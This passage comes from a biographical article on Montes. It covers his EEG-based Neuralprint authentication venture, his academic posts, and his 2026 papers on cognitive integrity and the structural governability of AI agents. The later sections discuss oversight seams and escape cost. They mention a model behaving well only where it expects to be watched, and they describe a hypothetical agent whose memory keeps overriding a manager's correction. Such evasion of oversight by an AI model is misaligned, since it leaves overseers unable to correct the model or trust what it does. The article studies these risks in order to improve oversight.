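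Montes's own company in this area, Neuralprint, planned only to read brain activity, using electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up tiny voltage changes from large groups of neurons. EEG signals differ somewhat from person to person, so they can in principle replace a password. In a typical system, a new user wears a headset while resting or doing a set task. Software removes the noise from blinks and muscles, measures features such as the signal's strength at each frequency, and stores the result as a template. At each login, the user repeats the procedure, and the software accepts the login if the new recording is similar enough to the template.

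It is difficult to decide what counts as similar enough. Suppose the system requires a similarity of 0.80. A real user who scores 0.86 on most days but 0.77 after a bad night is locked out that day. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 fixes that but also admits a stranger who scores 0.76. Engineers summarize this trade-off with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly rejects users as often as it wrongly accepts impostors. For brainwave login, that rate can rise from 6.7% a day after enrolment to 14.3% after a year, when the system would reject about one in seven real users and accept about one in seven impostors. Updating the template after each successful login helps.

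Montes gave no accuracy figure for Neuralprint in his applications to Project Catalyst, a fund for projects on the Cardano blockchain. In the application that Lido Nation reproduces, he wrote of rival security systems, "Existing Systems Aren't As Secure As Advertised. Ours Is." An existing public prototype used psychometrics, the measurement of psychological traits, to create unique blockchain tokens, and the new money was for work on brainwaves. Montes asked for $114,000 over six months, including $22,800 for two slim EEG headsets, or $11,400 each. He described the product as "inexpensive", which these headsets were not, though development equipment often costs more than what a company eventually sells.

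Montes also planned to both authenticate people and identify their states of mind, including mental load, fear and sleep. These aims conflict because recognizing a person requires features that stay the same whether the person is calm or frightened, while recognizing fear requires features that frightened people have in common. A product could do both in sequence, first confirming who the user is and then, for example, blocking a bank transfer if the user seems to be acting under threat. But it might also block a transfer by an anxious customer who urgently needs the money.

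In this application, Montes proposed to analyse existing datasets and publish tokens representing the average brain states of groups. Averaging protects privacy, which matters on a ledger that nobody can erase, but it removes the individual differences that authentication depends on, so the research would not have shown whether Neuralprint could recognize anyone. In a separate application, Project Catalyst's *Neuralprint*, he asked for $120,000 to develop algorithms and fit them to a headset. He said that the sensitive parts would not be public, so outsiders could not have checked the security claim.

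Montes called the technology "patent-pending" in both applications. The California Institute for Human Science now describes it as "patented neural identity technology", but gives no patent number and doesn't say what the patent covers. Even a granted patent would be weak evidence of accuracy, because examiners mainly assess whether an invention is new and not obvious.

The name has since taken on a broader meaning. DeepFest's *Your 'Neuralprint'* (2025), a twenty-minute session with no speaker named in the listing, presented the neuralprint as a personal signature that would shape the media people consume, the art they make and how they look after their mental health. For those uses, reading states of mind would matter more than confirming identity, and a mistake would usually do less harm than letting a thief into an account.

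### Pathform, VERSES AI and the band

Montes also founded Pathform, a web app for what Mondo.NYC calls "cultivating qualities of consciousness". SingularityNET helped incubate it, and Montes later added the Neuralprint prototype. The app applies his earlier idea of combining contemplative training with measurement.

According to his Catalyst applications, Montes was director of communications and a researcher at VERSES AI. They also list him as SingularityNET's "Head of People". VERSES was working on the "Spatial Web", a proposed network linking physical places and objects with digital ones. In 2022 it appointed Karl Friston as its chief scientist. Friston's free-energy principle underlies Montes's early papers.

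Montes is also a founding member and guitarist of Desdemona's Dream, also called the Jam Galaxy Band, whose singer is an AI-powered humanoid robot. Mondo.NYC calls the band the first music act of its kind.

### Posts in 2026

Montes is founding principal of Neural Axis, which he started in 2011. The California Institute for Human Science describes the venture's work as research and development in fields from neurotechnology and robotics to AI governance.

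His main academic post is chair and programme director of the institute's Master of Science in AGI. EdTech Chronicle's *California Institute for Human Science Launches First Accredited Graduate Program* (2026) lists Goertzel and Matthew Iklé as the other initial faculty and 28 September 2026 as the start of the first quarter. Students attend live classes online.

The degree takes six quarters and 58 units, according to the California Institute for Human Science's *Master of Science in Artificial General Intelligence*. Two courses on consciousness account for 8 units, and two on ethics and society for another 8. Students spend 10 units on a final project and 8 on electives such as robotics. The remaining 24 units cover theories of intelligence, algorithms, neural systems, research methods and self-improving AI. Students may use AI to write code if they can show that the code does what the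 assignment requires.

The syllabus includes the transformer networks behind today's leading models, but it also gives a prominent place to Hyperon, Goertzel's own framework. Few other degrees could offer students the chance to learn Hyperon from its designer, though they will need to look elsewhere for criticism of it.

WSCUC, a commission that accredits universities mainly in the western United States, accredits the institute as a whole. WSCUC's *California Institute for Human Science* dates that accreditation from 2021 and lists the AGI degree as implemented in 2026. The institute had the equivalent of 51 full-time graduate students, and its next accreditation visit is due in autumn 2027. Stanford and Caltech have the same accreditor, as reported in EdTech Chronicle's announcement, but accreditation means that an institution meets the commission's standards, not that its courses match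 Stanford's.

Florida Atlantic University lists Montes as Distinguished Senior Fellow in Cognitive Security at its Center for the Future of AI, Mind and Society. Cognitive security is concerned with protecting people's thinking from manipulation. The philosopher Susan Schneider directs the centre, and Baars is also a fellow there. Borio, the assistant director, says the centre studies how technological change affects society, culture and the economy.

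The California Institute for Human Science also lists Montes as a senior governance board member of the Aligned Sovereign Intelligence Institute. Despite the similar initials, the institute is separate from the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. ASI Alliance's *Team* lists Goertzel as the alliance's chief executive.

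## Cognitive integrity and the 2026 papers on AI alignment

In 2026 Montes turned to AI safety. Between 20 March and 14 May he posted six papers on the preprint server Preprints.org, on subjects from shopping assistants to the mathematics of networks. Most of them rely on one idea, cognitive integrity, which he sets out most fully in a four-page paper from late April.

### What the term means

In *The First Infrastructure of Intelligence* (2026), Montes defines cognitive integrity as a system's changing capacity to maintain "calibrated attention, trust, contestability, and decision under pressure". The system can be a person, a laboratory team, an institution or a public. Trust is calibrated when it matches the reliability of what is trusted. A doctor who accepts nearly everything a diagnostic program suggests has calibrated trust if the program is nearly always right, but not if it is right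 two times in three. Contestability means that someone can still challenge a conclusion and get it changed. Montes's definition in March did not include contestability. The addition is useful because a team can be attentive and decisive and still have no way of learning that it is wrong.

The idea is broader than individual rationality because people do much of their thinking together and with tools. Montes's example is ship navigation, which takes a crew and its instruments. A ship whose officers all reason perfectly can still run aground if the officer taking the bearings cannot quickly reach the one steering.

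It also differs from model alignment, which concerns whether an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people want. A ministry's staff could read nothing but the summaries of a well-aligned model, or could soon notice that the model they used was badly aligned.

### Why evidence of alignment depends on judgment

Montes argues that people and institutions decide whether a model is aligned. They set its objectives, choose the tests, interpret the results and authorize its use. They increasingly rely on AI to search, summarize, remember and forecast, so AI shapes what they see when they make those decisions. If their judgment gets worse, their verdict on a model becomes less trustworthy even if the model stays the same.

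In a hypothetical example, a review board examines 1,000 models, 100 of which have a serious fault, and never rejects a sound one. When members read the test records themselves, they catch 90 of the faulty models, so 10 of the 910 they approve are faulty, or 1.1%. When they rely on AI summaries instead, they catch only 50, so 50 of the 950 they approve are faulty, or 5.3%. An approved model is then nearly five times as likely to be faulty, even though the board reviewed the same models.

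The argument applies even if the AI isn't hostile, since a summary that omits important information is enough. But it concerns only the evidence about alignment. A model could be aligned even if nobody could tell, so Montes goes too far when he calls cognitive integrity "the substrate beneath alignment".

AI can also improve people's judgment. A board with time to read only 50 of 400 test records might catch more faults if software picked out the 50 strangest. Montes has no measurements to show which effect is larger. His test allows for both, since he asks whether people can contest a summary, reconstruct how it came about and fit the result into their own judgment. A board that regularly checks summaries against the original records would pass, but one whose members had forgotten how to read the records would fail.

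### Failed reintegration and its remedies

Montes uses the Markov blanket, the boundary from his neuroscience papers, to track where a person's or institution's own thinking stops and a tool's begins. He cites "Causal Biomimesis" for the idea that people move their thinking into tools and then reorganize around them. He does not mind if the boundary moves, but he worries about "failed reintegration", in which a person or institution that has come to depend on AI can no longer bring its functions back together into a working whole.

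Montes uses the term "cognitive debris" for leftovers such as a rule that keeps running because nobody knows it is there. For example, a city housing office might use AI to rank applications. Over three years, the staff who knew the criteria leave, and the appeals desk can see each applicant's score but not the reasons for it. A rule that lowered the scores of people from one estate could then keep running long after the city had demolished the estate. The equivalent in one person might be a firm opinion about a mortgage that came from an AI assistant and that the person cannot explain.

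The office could switch the system off for a week to find out how dependent it had become. Montes agrees that such a test of reversibility is informative, but he expects some changes to be permanent. For those, he asks whether the new arrangement keeps enough memory, agency, provenance and contestability to count as a healthy successor to the old one.

He calls the safeguards "cognitive rails". Provenance records show where a piece of information came from and what happened to it afterwards, and authenticated identities show who was responsible. Protected channels for dissent let a clerk report a bad rule without the approval of the manager who wrote it. Interfaces can shorten information but should keep its assumptions easy to find. Most of these are ordinary administrative tools, so the housing office could adopt them now. But they can become empty routines that don't protect anyone's judgment,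 for example when a log gains 10,000 entries a day and nobody checks a sample of them.

Montes is more even-handed about who should control such systems than he was in the 2019 case for decentralized AI. He thinks federated control, in which many bodies each run their own part, makes simultaneous failure and capture by a single party less likely, but can fragment judgment if the bodies share too few records and standards. Centralized control can allow a fast, coherent response, but it can also concentrate error and amplify a fragile consensus. If ten hospitals use one diagnostic system, a fault reaches all of them at once. If each has its own, one may fail at a time, but perhaps nobody will connect scattered reports about the same harmful drug. Montes concludes that the label matters less than whether an arrangement keeps people in touch with reality and able to correct it. That is a better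 standard than decentralization alone, although it gives less reason to prefer a network like SingularityNET.

### A record of preferences that the user governs

In March, *Personal Intelligence* (Montes, 2026) applied cognitive integrity to individuals. By then, AI assistants had begun to buy things and manage email as well as make recommendations. Montes argues that whoever governs an assistant's memory can influence what its user sees, what they believe they want and what they do. He therefore proposes a "Personal Preference Substrate", a record of preferences that stays mainly on the user's devices and that the user can inspect, correct, delete and take to another assistant.

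The record is a graph, a network of linked facts. An entry such as "avoids wool" would link to the evidence for it (a returned jumper, say), the contexts where it applies, a confidence level, and a date or event that should prompt a fresh check. Returning a purchase would count for more than clicking on one, because it takes the user time and effort. The assistant could also ask short, optional questions.

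Montes sets six rules for the record:

1. The user governs it.
2. It changes with new evidence.
3. It keeps the reasons for each belief.
4. It allows for beliefs going out of date.
5. A boundary layer controls what other systems can see.
6. Uncertain claims about the world stay separate from the user's preferences.

Montes uses the example of a household appliance to show why the last rule matters. An assistant recommends one that suits the buyer perfectly and has excellent reviews. But professional reviewers test for only a few weeks, and owners on user forums know that one of its parts wears out after 12 to 18 months. The assistant's advice is therefore bad even though it understood the buyer. Montes wants it to show such conflicts between sources rather than average them into what he calls a "beige summary".

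The boundary layer also limits what an assistant may do. It can act only with consent, with the least access the task requires, and in ways the user can reverse or has explicitly confirmed. It might draft an email but not send it. For financial, medical and legal decisions, it should ask the user, however confident it is. For an individual, Montes says, cognitive integrity means being able to notice what a system has inferred, inspect the basis for it, correct the inference without penalty and resist manipulation.

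A record detailed enough to serve people well would also be very useful for manipulating them. Montes would share only what each task needs, but concedes that small disclosures add up and can identify someone. The boundary layer also can't make a shop forget a customer's budget once it has seen it. Companies would have to accept the record, but they profit from keeping their own. European law helps by giving people a right to move their data, but Montes leaves the business model unresolved and admits that a common format would require competitors to cooperate.

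### Good endpoints and bad routes

In *Path-Sensitive AGI Alignment* (2026), Montes extends the idea from a person's choices to the development of AGI. He objects to "snapshot" evaluation, which judges a system by its present behaviour, because "a good endpoint can still be reached by a bad journey". Two projects may produce similar systems while one leaves people less able to understand, reverse or correct what they have built.

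Montes represents AI development as movement through a space of possible states. Each state includes the model, its environment, its stored memories, the means of governing it, the institutions that depend on it and people's capacity to evaluate it. Cognitive integrity is one of the variables to track as the state changes.

Another is escape cost, which is what it would take to move a system off its present course and onto a better one. The system is like a ball in a valley. After a small push up the slope, the ball rolls back. The escape cost is the effort needed to get it over the lowest pass.

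Suppose two companies use the same scheduling agent and get the same test results. The first still has planners who make a schedule by hand every month, and it could replace the agent in two weeks. The second has no planners left and runs twelve other programs that rely on the agent's records, so replacing the agent would take 39 weeks. Both arrangements get the same score in a snapshot, but the second has an escape cost almost twenty times as high when measured in time.

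The paper also includes "viability floors", minimum levels that a route must not fall below. A floor could rule out a plan in which reviewers' ability to catch faults dropped from 90% to 40% before recovering, because they might approve something irreversible in the meantime.

Low escape cost is not always desirable, however. If overseers can redirect a system in an afternoon, a thief with their password may be able to do the same. People would also want a system on a good course to be hard to divert. The useful question is who can redirect the system easily. Escape cost is also hard to express in a single unit, because weeks of work, money and political effort do not convert easily into one another. Montes presents *Path-Sensitive AGI Alignment* as a scaffold of definitions and acknowledges that it supplies no calibrated empirical model of deployed systems.

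### Structural governability

In *Agentic AI Systems Should Be Evaluated for Structural Governability*, Montes (2026) asks a more practical version of the same question about AI agents, which plan, use tools and carry memories between sessions. His opening example is an agent that passes every benchmark, chooses the right tools, gives acceptable answers and clears the safety filters. But all its important planning passes through one memory module that neither the user nor the operator can inspect, and that module has gradually come to favour a few stored strategies.

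Suppose such an agent orders supplies for a chain of cafés. In the first month, its memory module retrieves forty different ways of filling an order. By the sixth month it retrieves three, all using the same wholesaler. The agent still passes its tests because the wholesaler is reliable. Then deliveries start arriving late. The manager corrects one order, but the next morning the module retrieves the same plan and the agent orders from the same wholesaler again.

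Montes calls a system structurally governable if people can observe how its parts coordinate and redirect them before the result is irreversible. He pays most attention to "seams", the points where information, permission or control passes from one part to another. He sets four conditions, and the café agent meets none of them.

| Condition | What goes wrong at the cafés |
|---|---|
| People can reconstruct what happened well enough to diagnose a fault. | The manager cannot see which strategies the module retrieved. |
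| They can intervene at the seams that matter. | The manager sees each order only after the agent has placed it. |
| They can trace permissions, stored records and delegated powers to their source and revoke them. | Nobody can find and delete the records that favour the wholesaler. |
| They can redirect, narrow or stop the work without losing too much of its value. | The only cure is to erase the whole memory, including every café's delivery hours. |

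Governability is a matter of degree and depends on who is trying to govern the agent. If the agent's supplier can open the memory module but the manager cannot, the agent may be governable for the supplier but practically ungovernable for the manager. Montes connects this asymmetry with cognitive integrity because the manager seems to be in charge but can no longer understand or contest what the agent does.

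He proposes three layers of evidence. The first comes from the system's design, before anyone runs it. A map of the café agent would show that every plan passes through one memory module.

The second comes from logs of the running system. One candidate statistic, by Mark Bailey and Montes's Florida Atlantic colleague Susan Schneider, is based on mutual information, which measures how much one part's activity reveals about another's. Two switches that are each on half the time share one bit if they always match and none if they are unrelated. The method searches for a natural place to divide the network in two, then measures how strongly the halves are still linked. A rising value may mean that once-separate parts now depend on each other through a few connections.

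The third layer compares how systems with similar outputs behave over time and recover from a disturbance. For example, an investigator might remove the favoured wholesaler from two ordering agents and see which one finds a replacement. This is resource-intensive, so Montes reserves it for high-stakes systems, controlled comparisons and investigations after an incident. He is most confident in the first layer and least confident in the second.

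The first layer draws on his Morphological Participation Index, from *Morphology, Seam Topology, and Temporal Scaffolding in Complex Systems* (2026). The index scores an architecture from 0 to 1 on six properties: how hard it is to divide, how consistent its divisions are at different scales, its support for coordinated rhythms, its capacity to keep records, its range of timescales and its stability under disturbance. An optional total takes the weighted geometric mean of the scores, so that strength in one area cannot fully make up for weakness in another. With equal weights, five scores of 0.8 and one of 0.1 give about 0.57, compared with an ordinary average of 0.68. Montes's default weights are unequal, so the total would be about 0.49 if the weak score were for resistance to division and 0.65 if it were for stability. Any of these totals could hide a serious weakness, and Montes sensibly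 treats the six scores as the main result. A high total also does not mean that a system is safe. The index, which grew partly out of research on consciousness, gives higher scores to systems that are hard to divide, whereas an engineer trying to isolate a faulty module would want one that divides easily.

Montes wants benchmarks to include corrupted memories and delayed human intervention, and to measure how long an agent takes to stop safely. He also wants builders to add controls where components meet, such as approval steps, expiry dates for old records and ways to undo an action. He asks that papers claiming an agent is safe or ready for use include a short appendix listing its components, memories, tools, logs and points where a person can refuse an action. He expects resistance because many researchers regard these as engineering details. The appendix is probably his most useful proposal,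 since it doesn't depend on the unproven statistics.

### Objections and admissions

Montes agrees that output tests are indispensable and also wants agents tested under stress, so his disagreement with defenders of output testing is smaller than his paper's title suggests. They could argue that the café agent's outputs did eventually go wrong, and that a test with a late wholesaler would have caught the problem. But nobody can list every change in the world beforehand, and a passed test does not show where to intervene when something fails.

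Others would rather put the effort into training better-aligned models. Montes, who calls training and controls complements, replies that good training does not settle whether the whole system, with its tools and memories, can still be interrupted. He is right, but better controls cannot replace better training either, because logs and approval steps are less useful if a capable model behaves well only where it expects people to look.

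He thinks the strongest objection is that his structural measures are proxies, which can mislead when the records are thin or distorted. "We do not have a complete answer to this objection," he writes. He would treat the measures as reasons to investigate, never use them to certify a system, and give priority to tests of behaviour and intervention. In the companion paper on consciousness, *Morphology and the Structural Preconditions of Basin Formation* (2026), he says that the index's scaling and weights are placeholders until researchers have enough comparison cases. To start calibrating them, researchers could build 100 agents, put a hidden bottleneck in 50, and have people who do not know which agents have it try to redirect all 100. If the scores failed to predict which agents resisted, the measures would need to change.

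Cognitive integrity is harder to test because it covers so much. The California Institute for Human Science describes it as what "minds, AI, institutions, and societies" need to keep their functional coherence as they change. A cult could fit that description, since cults can be very coherent. Montes's definition is better because it requires calibration and contestability, which a cult lacks. But it combines several abilities, and some can improve while others decline. After adopting AI, a team might report its doubts more often but lose the skill of building its own forecasts. Montes gives no rule for deciding whether that team's integrity has risen or fallen.

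The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a policy organization, uses the term more narrowly, to mean the capacity to think and decide on one's own terms rather than under "engineered influence". Its *cognitive integrity* project examines whether European rules protect people's thinking. CFG found that many of these rules suit harms with a distinct time and cause but miss effects that build up slowly. Montes sees a weakness much like this in snapshot evaluation. CFG, too, says that researchers still have to develop the benchmarks.

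Montes names several things that researchers could measure separately. In April he listed calibration, willingness to report uncertainty, independent model-building, resistance to artificial consensus and the ability to reconstruct the reasons for a decision. In March he suggested counting how often users inspect or edit what an assistant has recorded about them, though a low count could mean either that the record is accurate or that nobody is reading it. Planting a few errors in the record would show which. Researchers could also insert mistakes into a review board's AI summaries and compare how many the members catch before and after a year of relying on them.
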